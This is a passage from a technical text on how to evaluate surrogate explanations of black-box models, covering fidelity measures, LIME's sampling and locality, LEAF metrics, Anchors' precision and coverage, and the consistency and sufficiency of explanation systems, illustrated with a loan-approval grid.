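A surrogate can be about as accurate as the black box and still disagree with it often, because a and b can cancel out. The surrogate "approve when i is at least 6" disagrees with the black box on 29 of the 100 applicants. Suppose the black box is right about 15 of these, the surrogate is right about the other 14, and both are right about everyone else. Their accuracies are then 86% and 85%. Munoz and colleagues measure performance degradation by dividing the difference between the two accuracies by their average. Here it is about 0.01, which looks excellent despite the 29 disagreements. They rightly list this measure separately from fidelity.

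Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, give a similar example for a model and its updated version. If one is 90% accurate and the other 91%, they can disagree on 1% to 19% of cases. The upper limit is the sum of the two error rates, because at least one model must be wrong wherever they disagree.

Large disagreement between equally accurate models also occurs in practice. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, trained the same image classifier five times on the same data, varying only the random elements of training. Every run was about 91.7% accurate, but pairs of runs disagreed on an average of about 8% of the test images, roughly half the maximum that their error rates allow.

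Because of the upper limit, two models that are each 95% accurate must agree on at least 90% of inputs, even if neither was fitted to the other. In Craven and Shavlik's experiment on protein-coding DNA, the network had an error rate of 5.9% and the C4.5 tree one of 9.7%, so they must have agreed on at least 84.4% of cases. The tree that TREPAN extracted from the network agreed with it on 92.4%, only 8 percentage points above that minimum. For heart disease, the minimum is only 55.5%, and TREPAN reached 94.1%.

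### Missing what the black box adds

A surrogate can match a black box closely and still lack whatever made the black box worth using. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested this on neural networks that predict numbers, using a measure called the linearity score:

λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x)),

where g is the linear function that comes closest to the network f in mean squared error. The score is the R² of the best linear surrogate. If it is close to 1, the network behaves almost like a weighted sum of its inputs.

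Each experiment compared the network with two linear models, a baseline trained on the real outcomes and a surrogate trained on the network's outputs. The last three columns show each model's R² against the real outcomes.

| Data | Linearity score | Network | Linear baseline | Linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial curve | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Medical insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

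The artificial data, used to check that the score behaves sensibly, followed the curve y = x sin(x) with some noise. The curve is symmetric about zero, so the best straight line through it is flat and explains none of the variation.

On the insurance data, the surrogate reproduced 92% of the variation in the network's outputs. But it predicted actual costs worse than both the network and the baseline, which was trained without the network's outputs. A linear model fitted directly to the costs would have been a better guide to what makes patients expensive than the surrogate's weights.

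The surrogate failed to beat the baseline because the baseline is already the linear model that best fits the costs in the training data. A linear surrogate can hardly improve on that, whichever network it imitates. The network's advantage, 0.87 against 0.78, comes from curves and interactions that no linear model can express. The surrogate misses 8% of the network's variation, which could account for nearly all of that advantage. TREPAN's trees could beat trees trained on the data because algorithms for learning trees rarely find the best tree, and the extra labels from the network probably helped the search.

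The size of the surrogate's shortfall is harder to explain. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits on the inputs used for scoring, only linear patterns in the network's errors could make the surrogate trail the baseline. Those patterns would have to account for 0.11 of the variance in costs, out of 0.13 for all of the network's errors. A linear correction would then raise the network's R² to 0.98, which is implausible. Some of the gap probably comes from how the surrogate was trained or from the choice of test cases.

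Eshbaugh also trained a network to predict California house prices, using only areas in the middle 80% of incomes. The linearity score was about 0.65 both for these areas and for the richest tenth, but 0.29 for the poorest tenth. In the middle group, the surrogate's typical error in predicting prices was larger than the network's by 0.199. In the richest tenth it was smaller by 0.086, because the network did much worse there. The surrogate's fidelity was about the same in these two groups, so it did not show that the network had become less accurate than the surrogate in the richest tenth.

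A surrogate is supposed to copy the network's errors, so these results do not count against R² as a measure of fidelity. But it is a mistake to treat a surrogate with high fidelity as a source of knowledge about house prices or medical costs.

An easy precaution is to train a baseline, a simple model of the same kind as the surrogate, directly on the real outcomes and score it on the same held-out inputs for accuracy and agreement with the black box. If the baseline agrees with the black box almost as often as the surrogate does, a high fidelity score mostly reflects how predictable the task is. If the baseline is about as accurate as the black box, the bank or hospital may not need the black box, as Rudin argues for COMPAS.

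## Neighbourhood accuracy of a local surrogate

Researchers evaluate a local surrogate by its neighbourhood accuracy, which is how well it agrees with the black box on inputs close to the one it explains. Testing it on all inputs would be unfair because it describes the black box only near that one input.

On the loan grid, nine applicants are at most one step in income and one in debt from the applicant with an income of 8 and a debt of 2, including that applicant. The rule "approve when income exceeds debt" approves all nine, but the black box rejects the two with an income of 9 and a debt of 1 or 2. The rule therefore agrees with the black box on 7 of 9 inputs (78%), compared with 96% over the whole grid. A wider or narrower neighbourhood would give a different figure, so the score is hard to interpret unless the neighbourhood is defined.

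### How LIME builds a local surrogate

LIME looks for a simple model with little weighted disagreement L near the input x. For linear surrogates, Ribeiro and colleagues define this disagreement as

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

The sum runs over altered inputs z. Each z′ is a simplified description of z, such as a list of which words of a text are still present. D is the distance from x, and the kernel width σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. If D counts steps on the loan grid and σ is 2, an applicant one step away has a weight of 0.78 and one four steps away has a weight of 0.02.

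For data in tables, the documentation of the LIME software package gives these default steps:

1. Draw 5,000 artificial inputs. Numerical features come from normal distributions with the means and standard deviations of the training data, and categories appear as often as in the training data.
2. Query the black box on each artificial input.
3. Weight each one by its closeness to x, with σ equal to 0.75 times the square root of the number of features.
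4. Select up to ten features and fit a ridge regression, which is a linear model with a penalty for large coefficients.
5. Return the coefficients, the surrogate's prediction for x and an R² score.

By default, the package also divides numerical features into quartiles, so a coefficient may refer to "income in the top quarter" rather than income itself.

By default, the artificial inputs are spread around the average of the training data, not around x. Only the weights make the surrogate local, and they do this poorly when there are many features. With 30 independent features, the default σ is about 4.1 standard deviations. If x is an average input, roughly three quarters of the artificial inputs have weights between 0.1 and 0.3, so the regression hardly favours any of them.

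### Three ways to measure agreement

The simplest measure is the gap |f(x) − g(x)| at the input itself. Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar (2018), in *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations*, give a counterexample to relying on it. A linear surrogate whose coefficients are all zero and whose constant term is f(x) matches the black box perfectly at x but does not show which features matter.

A second option is to measure agreement within a fixed radius of x. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) draw inputs uniformly from a ball around x and compare the black box's labels with the surrogate's scores. They express the radius as a fraction of the distance from x to the furthest case in the dataset, because distances depend on the data.

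The third option is to average over a sampled neighbourhood, in which some inputs may be likelier than others. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, define neighbourhood fidelity as

F(f, g, N) = E[(g(x′) − f(x′))²],

where x′ comes from a distribution N around x. Lower values are better, despite the name. If N puts all its probability on x, the formula gives the squared gap at the input itself.

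The table compares two surrogates for the applicant with an income of 8 and a debt of 2. The second, "approve unless 2i − d is 16 or more", is a linear rule fitted to the nine closest applicants.

| Applicants compared | Number | "Approve when i exceeds d" | "Approve unless 2i − d is 16 or more" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant alone | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Within one step | 9 | 78% | 100% |
| Within two steps | 20 | 80% | 90% |
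| Whole grid | 100 | 96% | 43% |

In the second rule, income counts against an applicant and debt counts in their favour. That is accurate in this corner of the grid, though absurd for the grid as a whole. An applicant here with an income of 9 and a debt of 2 can get the loan by borrowing a little more elsewhere.

The choice of measure matters as well as the choice of inputs. Laugel and colleagues use the AUC, which is the chance that the surrogate scores a random input from one class higher than a random input from the other. Random guessing gives 0.5. Suppose the one-line rule scores applicants by how far income exceeds debt. The black box rejects two of the nine applicants, and those two score higher than all the others apart from one tie, so the AUC is only 0.04. The same rule agrees with the black box on 78% of these applicants, but a rule that approves everyone would agree equally often.

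Plumb, Perer and colleagues also tested whether neighbourhood fidelity matters to users. They trained neural networks with an extra penalty for being hard to approximate by a linear model near each training case. On most datasets, this reduced LIME's neighbourhood error by more than half, with little or no loss of accuracy. They then asked 60 people to raise a predicted house price by a fixed amount, changing one feature at a time and seeing a new explanation after each change. The 54 whose results they kept needed an average of 8.0 changes with the specially trained network and 11.5 with an ordinary one. This is encouraging, but the two conditions used different black boxes, and the specially trained network's predictions may also have been easier to control.

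In the same experiments, LIME's error at the input was almost identical to its error over the neighbourhood, probably because the neighbourhood was very narrow (a tenth of a standard deviation). MAPLE, another method, had a neighbourhood error about twice its error at the input on one dataset.

### What "local" should mean

Laugel and colleagues tested LIME on two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class, with a random forest as the black box. They used LIME to explain three points where the forest's boundary ran in different directions, but LIME's three linear boundaries had similar slopes. LIME also agreed with the forest less within a small radius than within a large one, the opposite of what one would want from a local method. They attribute this to LIME sampling the whole input space, which lets features with an influence everywhere mask those that matter only nearby.

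Narrowing the kernel helped only a little on real data. On a dataset of credit card defaults, the average AUC within a radius of 5% was 0.67 for LIME and 0.70 with the best narrower kernel. Laugel and colleagues then tried a method that searches outwards from x until it finds the nearest input with a different label, and fits the surrogate to inputs sampled around that point. This raised the AUC on the credit default data to 0.85, and the method also did best on the other three real datasets.

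For the applicant with an income of 8 and a debt of 2, the nearest rejection is one step away, at an income of 9. A surrogate centred there would describe the odd corner, which this applicant needs to know about before accepting a pay rise. The diagonal boundary is more than four steps away and would hardly affect the surrogate. However, this method shows what would change the decision, not how the black box treats similar applicants. For an applicant far from any boundary, these two explanations can involve quite different inputs.

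MAPLE, which Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar introduced, learns the neighbourhood from the data. It trains a random forest and gives most weight to the training cases that often end up in the same leaves as x. The neighbourhood can then stop where the output jumps, which makes a linear surrogate more accurate but can also hide the jump. Around the same applicant, a learned neighbourhood might stop at an income of 8, and the surrogate would be perfectly accurate without showing the rejections just beyond that point. A fixed neighbourhood includes inputs on both sides of the jump, so a linear model fits neither side well. Plumb and his co-authors recommend checking whether the learned neighbourhood is lopsided around x, which suggests a jump nearby.

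Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, separated the effect of sampling from that of the surrogate's form. They compared LIME with LEMON, which also fits a linear model but samples directly from the neighbourhood, and with their own method, which samples like LEMON but fits a line that can bend. LEMON's typical error was 47% lower than LIME's on average and their own method's was 65% lower, so better sampling accounted for most of the gain.

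LIME does worse partly because the other two methods fitted their surrogates to inputs from the same distribution as the test, and LIME did not. For a neural network trained on wine data, LIME with a kernel width of 4 had a root mean squared error of 0.81. When the black box returns probabilities, a surrogate that always predicted 0.5 would have an error of at most 0.5. At that kernel width, many test inputs probably lay far outside the data on which LIME had fitted its line, and the line gave values below 0 or above 1.

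There may be no single correct neighbourhood. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) rejects a "right level of locality" and proposes letting users vary it, with a preference for surrogates that hold over a wide area. Measuring agreement at several radii, as in the table for the loan grid, takes little computation and shows how far readers can trust the surrogate.

### The LEAF measures

Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, combine several measures for local linear explanations in a software framework called LEAF. Besides limiting an explanation to K features, they measure four properties:

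- Local concordance is max(0, 1 − |f(x) − g(x)|), where g uses only the K features shown to the user.
- Local fidelity is the agreement between f and g on artificial inputs around x, as an F1 score.
- Reiteration similarity is how far repeated runs choose the same features. For each pair of runs, it divides the number of features in both explanations by the number in at least one, and then averages the results.
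- Prescriptivity is how well the surrogate locates the black box's boundary. It takes the closest point x\* at which g equals ½ and computes max(0, 1 − 2|f(x\*) − ½|).

The first measure's restriction to K features matters for SHAP, because SHAP's contributions add up exactly to the black box's output only if the user sees all of them. Amparore and colleagues explained a random forest's prediction that a person frequently consumed caffeine. The forest used ten features, and its output was 0.72. SHAP's top four features gave 0.67, for a concordance of 0.95. LIME's concordance averaged 0.78 over 50 runs, an average gap of 0.22, which is enough to lower 0.72 to the threshold of 0.5. With a larger gap, a person can receive an explanation for the wrong decision. This happens when the one-line rule is applied to the four exceptions on the loan grid, where its concordance is zero.

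By contrast, LIME scored higher than SHAP on local fidelity (0.76 against 0.38). Amparore and colleagues caution that this measure favours LIME, which chooses its surrogate to fit such a neighbourhood. SHAP compares x with a background value, such as the average input, so its linear model need not fit the inputs close to x.

SHAP also had the better prescriptivity, despite its low local fidelity. A surrogate can be wrong about many neighbours and still put the decision boundary in roughly the right place. In another example, a neural network gave a heart-risk score of 0.81 to a 49-year-old woman who smoked. Changing three features as SHAP's explanation implied, including cutting her systolic blood pressure from 235 to 125.5, lowered the score to 0.49. Amparore and colleagues chose this case for its high prescriptivity. In their comparison on the caffeine data, explanations of neural networks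 generally did much worse.

Prescriptivity tests only one point. On the loan grid, the one-line rule implies that a rejected applicant with an income of 1 and a debt of 1 should earn more. An income of 2 is enough for approval, but an income of 9 leads to another rejection.

Reiteration similarity can show that a single explanation depends partly on random sampling, but it does not measure fidelity, since a method can give the same wrong explanation every time. SHAP was perfectly consistent on the caffeine data because ten features have only 1,024 subsets, few enough to evaluate them all. With more than about 11 features, its standard implementation samples the subsets, so repeated runs can differ.

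### Error close to the input

Burger gives the clearest demonstration that a good average can hide poor agreement near the input. The analysis starts from the distinction between the distribution used to fit a surrogate and the one used to evaluate it. If one divides the evaluation inputs into regions A₁, A₂ and so on, the total squared disagreement is

D = Σ μ(Aₖ) Dₖ,

where μ(Aₖ) is the share of inputs in a region and Dₖ is the average squared disagreement there. On the loan grid, the nine applicants around (8, 2) have a share of 0.09 and a disagreement of 2/9, and the other 91 have a share of 0.91 and a disagreement of 2/91. The total is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04, so the small neighbourhood contributes half of the error.

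When the black box and the surrogate both output probabilities, their squared disagreement is the amount by which the surrogate's expected Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome) would exceed the black box's if the black box's probabilities were correct. Suppose the black box gives a 0.7 probability of repayment and the surrogate gives 0.5. If 0.7 is the true probability, the surrogate's expected Brier score is 0.25 and the black box's is 0.21. The difference, 0.04, is the squared gap between 0.5 and 0.7.

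Burger also defines Target-Model Skill, which compares the surrogate's error with that of a reference predictor r:

TMS = 1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f).

A score of 1 means a perfect match, and a score of 0 means the surrogate does no better than the reference. R² is the special case in which r always predicts the mean of the black box's outputs on the evaluation inputs. With this reference, the one-line rule scores 0.83 on the whole grid but −0.29 on the nine applicants around (8, 2).

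The first experiment again used two crescents of points, but with a neural network as the black box. Burger picked 50 inputs to which the network gave a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. For each, Burger fitted a logistic surrogate (a weighted sum turned into a probability) to 3,000 inputs with random noise and tested it on 4,500 new ones from the same distribution. The baseline for skill was the network's average output on the fitting inputs.

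| Distance from the input | Share of test inputs | Squared disagreement | Target-Model Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| All | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

Disagreement close to the input was twice the overall figure, and at the input itself the surrogate's probability differed from the network's by 0.19 on average. The result was nearly the same whether Burger fitted the surrogates to the network's labels or to its probabilities.

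The inner region has so little influence because the noise had a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, which puts only about 4% of inputs within 0.3 of the centre. With ten features instead of two, the share would be between one and two in a billion, and an average over the sample would contain essentially no information about the region immediately around the input.

The size of the effect depends on the design. Burger chose inputs on the network's decision boundary, where its output changes quickly, and used noise wide enough to reach across both crescents. Narrower noise would probably have produced a better fit near the centre. But people are most likely to want explanations for boundary cases.

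### Perturbations that could not occur

A surrogate learns from artificial inputs its developer generates, and some of these may be unlike any real case. Burger's second experiment measured how often this happens. One test used two features with a correlation of 0.95 and counted an input as unusual if its density was below a threshold that about 90% of real inputs exceed. When each feature received independent noise of half a standard deviation, 38% of the generated inputs were unusual, compared with only 1% when the noise had the same correlation as the features.

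Results on real data were similar. For the radius and perimeter of tumour cells, which are almost perfectly correlated, 66% of inputs with separate noise were unusual, compared with 12% of those with correlated noise. For radius and texture, which are weakly related, the type of noise made little difference (7.5% against 7.3%).

However, correlated noise still produced impossible inputs, at a rate of about 73% for five features from the Adult census dataset. Resampling from the 150 most similar real records produced none.

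The 73% figure is not a failure rate for LIME. With LIME's own sampler and a different set of six Adult features (age, weekly hours and four categorical ones), only 0.2% of inputs were physically impossible, because the set excluded capital gains and losses. Odd inputs also do not prove that a surrogate is inaccurate.

### Similar predictions, different coefficients

In a third experiment, Burger tested whether the choice of artificial inputs changes the explanation. The black box was a random forest trained on the six Adult features. For each of 250 people, Burger used LIME's procedure to fit six surrogates, each on a different set of 1,500 inputs. Five sets came from the 150 most similar training records, either as whole records or with some columns shuffled to break the links between features. The sixth came from LIME's own sampler. Burger scored every surrogate on the 50 most similar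 real people not used in fitting.

| Source of inputs | Squared disagreement | Error at the input | Change in coefficients | Different top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole records | 0.0064 | 0.043 | – | – |
| Whole records, drawn again | 0.0064 | 0.044 | 0.019 | 8% |
| Numerical columns shuffled | 0.0064 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 16% |
| Categorical columns shuffled | 0.0066 | 0.034 | 0.048 | 18% |
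| All columns shuffled | 0.0066 | 0.034 | 0.060 | 20% |
| LIME's own sampler | 0.0172 | 0.089 | 0.247 | 90% |

The last two columns compare each surrogate with the one from the first row. Shuffling all the columns changed the most important feature for one person in five, but the surrogates predicted the forest's outputs on similar people almost equally well. Even a second draw from the same records changed it for 8% of people. Surrogates with different coefficients can therefore have similarly low errors. If two features usually rise together, for example, moving weight from one to the other in a linear model can have little effect on its predictions for real people.

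Using LIME's own sampler nearly tripled the surrogates' disagreement with the black box and changed the top feature for nine people in ten. Disagreement was higher in all ten random splits of the data. A detector of unusual inputs flagged 36% of the sampler's points, compared with 10% of real people. On the test cases, 18% of the surrogates' outputs were below 0 or above 1, so they could not be probabilities.

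The comparison somewhat favours the other five sets, because they came from real people similar to the test cases. LIME's sampler differed from the others in several ways at once, so Burger does not attribute its results to any one difference. The change in coefficients measures distance from another surrogate, not from the forest's true reasons, so it is not an error rate.

The evidence covers only binary classification on artificial and tabular data, with a few kinds of model, and the ten splits reuse one census dataset. Burger proposes no universal threshold for acceptable error but recommends reporting fidelity, the validity of the artificial inputs and the sensitivity of the coefficients separately.

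### R² in current practice

Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) surveyed LIME's variants in *Which LIME should I trust?* because there were so many that it had become hard to choose between them. Developers still commonly score a local surrogate by its R² on artificial inputs around x. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), a paper on energy systems, averages this R² over all test cases and takes a high value to mean that LIME's coefficients represent the model's local behaviour well.

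*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) tries to raise the score by replacing the linear surrogate with a more flexible one, a decision tree whose yes-or-no questions become gradual transitions. The method then adjusts the tree to follow the black box more closely. In tests explaining neural networks on eight datasets, this surrogate had the highest R² on seven, including 0.96 on California house prices, where the linear surrogate had 0.30. On the eighth, house prices in Ames, Iowa, the linear surrogate scored highest with 0.87, against 0.71 for the neural tree and 0.51 for an ordinary tree. A more complex surrogate is not always a closer match, so it is worth trying a linear one first.

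The extra flexibility has drawbacks. On images of handwritten digits, repeated explanations from the neural tree were less alike than those from the linear model (a similarity of 0.82 against 0.98). The tree is also harder to read because, with gradual transitions, an input goes partly down every branch. A rule taken from one path therefore only approximates the surrogate, and the R² of the whole tree does not apply to that rule.

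A higher R² can even accompany a worse explanation. In *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020) trained a small decision tree, whose true rules they could read directly, to identify which of 12 copyists had written a passage of a twelfth-century Bible. They used LIME to explain why the tree had attributed one passage to copyist 7, first with the original ten features and then after setting three randomly chosen features to −10, far outside the normal range.

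With the original features, LIME ranked the features in the tree's rules at the top and correctly showed which counted for and against copyist 7, but its R² was only 0.13. With the damaged features, the R² was 0.39, though LIME was wrong about whether some of the evidence counted for or against copyist 7. Dividing the features into ranges gave the lowest R², 0.09, but an explanation closer to the true rules than the one from the damaged features.

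Although this is a single passage and all three scores are low, the reason for the reversal is probably general. Both of the tree's rules for copyist 7 require the distance between columns to be above −0.10, and the damage had set it to −10, so LIME was describing the tree around an input that the tree would no longer attribute to copyist 7. A linear model may well fit better there, but it explains a different passage from the one the person asked about.

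## Rules that describe part of the input space

The conditions of an if-then rule specify which inputs it describes. For example, "If debt is at least 9, the bank rejects" makes no prediction about an applicant with a debt of 4. A local linear surrogate has no such conditions, so readers have to guess how far from the original input it still holds.

Researchers score such a rule by its coverage and precision, which are the completeness and soundness of a single rule. Coverage is the share of inputs to which the rule applies, and precision is the share of those inputs for which it predicts the black box's output correctly. On the loan grid, with equal weight on all 100 applicants, the rule "debt of at least 9, reject" applies to 20 applicants, so its coverage is 20%. It is wrong only for the applicant with an income of 10 and a debt of 9, so its precision is 95%. The rule "income of at least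 8 and debt of at most 5, approve" applies to 15 applicants, so its coverage is 15%. Those 15 include all four exceptions, so the rule is right for 11 and its precision is 73%.

### Buying precision with coverage

Both rules become perfect if one adds a condition that shuts out their errors.

| Rule | Applies to | Correct | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt at least 9: reject | 20 | 19 | 95% | 20% |
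| Debt at least 9, income at most 9: reject | 18 | 18 | 100% | 18% |
| Income at least 8, debt at most 5: approve | 15 | 11 | 73% | 15% |
| Income at least 8, debt from 3 to 5: approve | 9 | 9 | 100% | 9% |
| Income 8, debt 4: approve | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1% |

The last rule only restates the black box's decision on one input. Anyone can write such a rule for any input to any black box, so high precision means little unless the rule's coverage is also reported.

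Adding a condition to a rule never widens its coverage and does not always raise its precision. "Income of at least 8, approve" is right about 20 of 30 applicants (67%). Adding "debt of at most 2" leaves six applicants, and the rule is wrong about four of them, so precision falls to 33%. Changing which applicants a rule covers can also work better than just covering fewer of them. "Income of at least 8 and debt from 3 to 7, approve" covers 15 applicants, as many as the 73% rule, and is right about all of them. However, it does not cover an applicant with a debt of 2, so it cannot explain that applicant's decision.

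### How Anchors searches for a rule

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, introduced the best-known method for finding such rules, two years after LIME. An anchor is a rule A that applies to the original input and has a precision of at least τ, which they set to 0.95. Nobody can calculate the exact precision for a realistic black box, so the method requires only that

P(precision(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ,

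with δ = 0.05 in their experiments. Among the rules that pass, it prefers the one with the widest coverage. The search goes as follows:

1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to every input.
2. Extend it with each condition that the original input meets, which gives a set of candidate rules.
3. For each candidate, generate altered inputs that meet its conditions, query the black box, and count how often the output stays the same. Most queries go to candidates whose precision is hard to tell apart.
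4. Keep the ten candidates with the highest estimated precision.
5. If the lower confidence limit for a candidate's precision is above τ, record it as the answer, unless an earlier answer has wider coverage.
6. Extend the kept candidates again, dropping any whose coverage is no wider than that of the best answer so far, until none are left.

For the applicant with an income of 8 and a debt of 4, suppose the available conditions are "income at least 8", "debt at most 5" and "debt at least 3". Alone, they have precisions of 67%, 62% and 35%. Adding "debt at least 3" to the income condition raises precision to 75%, and adding "debt at most 5" instead raises it to 73%. Only the rule with all three conditions passes the threshold, with a precision of 100% and a coverage of 9%.

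The search can require many queries. The true precision of "debt of at least 9, reject" is exactly 0.95, so its lower confidence limit may never rise above the threshold, however long sampling continues. Ribeiro and his co-authors generated each explanation in seconds or minutes, but Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025) report in *MAnchors* that one explanation can take several hours in some settings. Their version stores broad, unfinished rules from earlier inputs and adapts them to new inputs. When they used it to explain the language model Llama 3 (8B), it was 8.74 times as fast as the original.

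### What the guarantee refers to

The 95% in the guarantee is a share of the altered inputs that the search generates, which may not resemble the inputs the black box receives in use. The other probability, 1 − δ, accounts for sampling error.

How the search alters inputs depends on the type of data. For tables, Anchors fixes the features named in the rule and takes the rest of the row from a validation dataset. This preserves the relationships among the other features but can break their relationships with the fixed ones. For images, it keeps some patches and lays another image over the rest. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that the results are quite unrealistic. Some of the altered pictures that a classifier still labelled "beagle" showed the dog underwater or with a human body.

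For text, the search described in the paper replaces words with similar ones so that the sentences stay coherent. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022), in *A Sea of Words*, found that the default software instead replaces each word outside the rule, with probability ½, by a placeholder for an unknown word. The software also looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the widest coverage, because calculating coverage can take a lot of computation.

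Their example is a positive restaurant review with the anchor "great, not, bad, fine", a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12. The coverage is measured over all the reviews, 12% of which contain these four words. The precision is measured only over copies of this one review with other words blanked out, and the classifier's output stayed positive for 97% of them. "The decor is fine, but the food is bad and the service not great" counts towards the coverage because it contains all four words, but it isn't a blanked-out copy of the original review, so the precision doesn't measure how the classifier labels it.

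Anchors came close to their target precision on test data. Ribeiro and colleagues explained three kinds of model on each of three tabular datasets. Average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, and was below 95% in two of the nine cases. Average coverage ranged from 1.1% to 28.6%. Simulated users who applied LIME's explanations to every test case were right only 66% to 81% of the time.

Coverage tends to be lowest near a decision boundary. A model gave one man a 0.57 probability of earning over $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction had nine conditions, though the data had only 12 features. On the loan grid, the widest perfect rule for the applicant with an income of 9 and a debt of 1 covers only the four exceptions.

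Even a precise rule may reveal little about the model's output for any other particular person. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out some patterns of outputs on a random sample of inputs that the prediction alone would have allowed. They prove that anchors are uninformative if the black box could be any decision tree, but informative if the tree is known to be shallow. For example, if a rule has 95% precision, a deep enough tree can still have a tiny region with a different output around any few applicants, with its outputs elsewhere adjusted to keep the precision at 95%. A shallow tree has too few regions for this.

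### Consistency and sufficiency

Precision scores one rule at a time. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, score a whole system that gives every input x an explanation e(x). They ask whether the black box treats inputs with the same explanation alike, and they make this exact in two ways:

consistency at x = P(f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x))

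sufficiency at x = P(f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) applies to x′).

Here x′ is another input from the evaluation distribution. Averaging over x gives a score for the whole system. For rules, sufficiency is precision measured on the evaluation distribution instead of on altered inputs.

Suppose 20 applicants have debts of at least 9. The bank rejects 19 of them and gives each the reason "your debt is at least 9". The twentieth, with an income of 10 and a debt of 9, gets a loan and a different reason. Consistency for the 19 is 100%, because everyone who received that reason was rejected. Sufficiency is 95%, because the reason also applies to the twentieth applicant, who was not rejected.

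The same thing happened with census data. Dasgupta and his co-authors used Anchors to explain why a model predicted that a 38-year-old man earned at most $50,000. With a threshold of 0.5, the rule was that his education went no further than high school. Anchors gave this rule to 2,364 people in the test set, and the model predicted a low income for all of them. But the rule applied to 7,438 people in total, and the model predicted a low income for 7,049 (95%) of them. Raising the threshold to 0.95 added two conditions to the rule. Its sufficiency rose to 98%, but the number of people it applied to fell by more than three quarters, to 1,690.

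High consistency is easier to achieve than it sounds. SHAP's attributions add up to the black box's output minus a constant, so two inputs with the same attributions must have the same output. This makes SHAP perfectly consistent, along with any other method whose attributions add up this way, regardless of how it divides the credit among the features.

For a surrogate, consistency also differs from the agreement rate. If the explanation is only whether income exceeds debt, 41 approved applicants have the same explanation as the four exceptions. Consistency is 41/45 for each of the 41, 4/45 for each exception and 1 for the other 55 applicants, which averages 0.93. The one-line surrogate's agreement rate is 0.96. Consistency is lower because it is the accuracy of guessing an applicant's output by copying that of a random applicant with the same explanation, while the surrogate always predicts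 the more common output.

### Why explanations have to repeat

To estimate either score from n sampled inputs, Dasgupta and colleagues take each input in turn and find the others that share its explanation (for consistency) or to which its explanation applies (for sufficiency). They record the share of these with the same output, or zero if there are none, and average the results. The mean squared error of this estimate is at most

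4/n + (Σ p(π) exp(−(n − 1) q(π)))².

The sum runs over all explanations π, where p(π) is the share of inputs that receive π and q(π) is the share that match it. The first term bounds the variance, since replacing one sampled input changes the estimate by at most 4/n. The second term accounts for explanations without a match. If none of the other n − 1 inputs matches π, the estimate records a zero regardless of the true value. The probability of this is (1 − q(π))ⁿ⁻¹, which is at most exp(−(n − 1) q(π)).

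The number of different explanations therefore determines how much data an auditor needs. Dasgupta and his co-authors prove that K · (12/ε) · log(3/ε) inputs are enough for a mean squared error of ε, where K is the number of explanations. The bound is very cautious, at about 14 million inputs for K = 2,048 and ε = 0.01. About four inputs per explanation already keep the bias below 0.1, because no term in the sum can exceed 1/(2.7(n − 1)). Even fewer were enough in their experiment, which used decision trees as both black box and explanation, so the true scores were 1. With 2,048 leaves, and thus 2,048 explanations, the estimate reached 0.9 after 4,300 inputs.

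If nearly every input gets its own explanation, no estimator can work. The proof compares two explanation systems for a black box that approves half of an infinite set of equally likely inputs. One system gives every input a different explanation, so no explanation can be right for one input and wrong for another, and its consistency is 1. The other pairs each approved input with a rejected one and gives both the same explanation, so its consistency is 0.5. An auditor could tell the systems apart only by drawing both members of some pair, which has zero probability in a finite sample from an infinite set. Even with a finite set of a million possible applicants, a sample of 100 has only about a 0.5% chance of including a complete pair.

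Dasgupta et al. say that explanations must compress the inputs, with many inputs sharing each explanation. Without compression, their estimator gives misleadingly low scores. An explanation that highlights every word of a movie review has a true consistency and sufficiency of 1, but both estimates were 0 because no two reviews were identical. SHAP's estimated consistency was at most 0.03 on six datasets, although its true value is 1. Rounding the attributions to one decimal place raised the estimate to 0.95 on the census data but left it at 0 on chess positions. A low estimate can therefore mean either that the explanations are bad or that hardly any inputs shared an explanation with another input. Reporting the share of inputs with a unique explanation would help distinguish the two.

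The impossibility result assumes that an explanation applies only to the inputs that receive it. A rule can apply to many inputs even if only one person was ever given it, so its precision may still be testable. But narrow rules are also hard to test. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers an auditor who sees only a random sample of inputs with their outputs and explanations. To check an explanation, the auditor needs several sampled inputs inside the region it describes, so smaller regions require more data. In high dimensions the regions are often tiny. With 30 independent features, a rule that admits half the population on each feature covers about one person in a billion. The task is easier for someone who can query the black box freely, because they can make up inputs that meet the rule's conditions.

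### Joining local explanations

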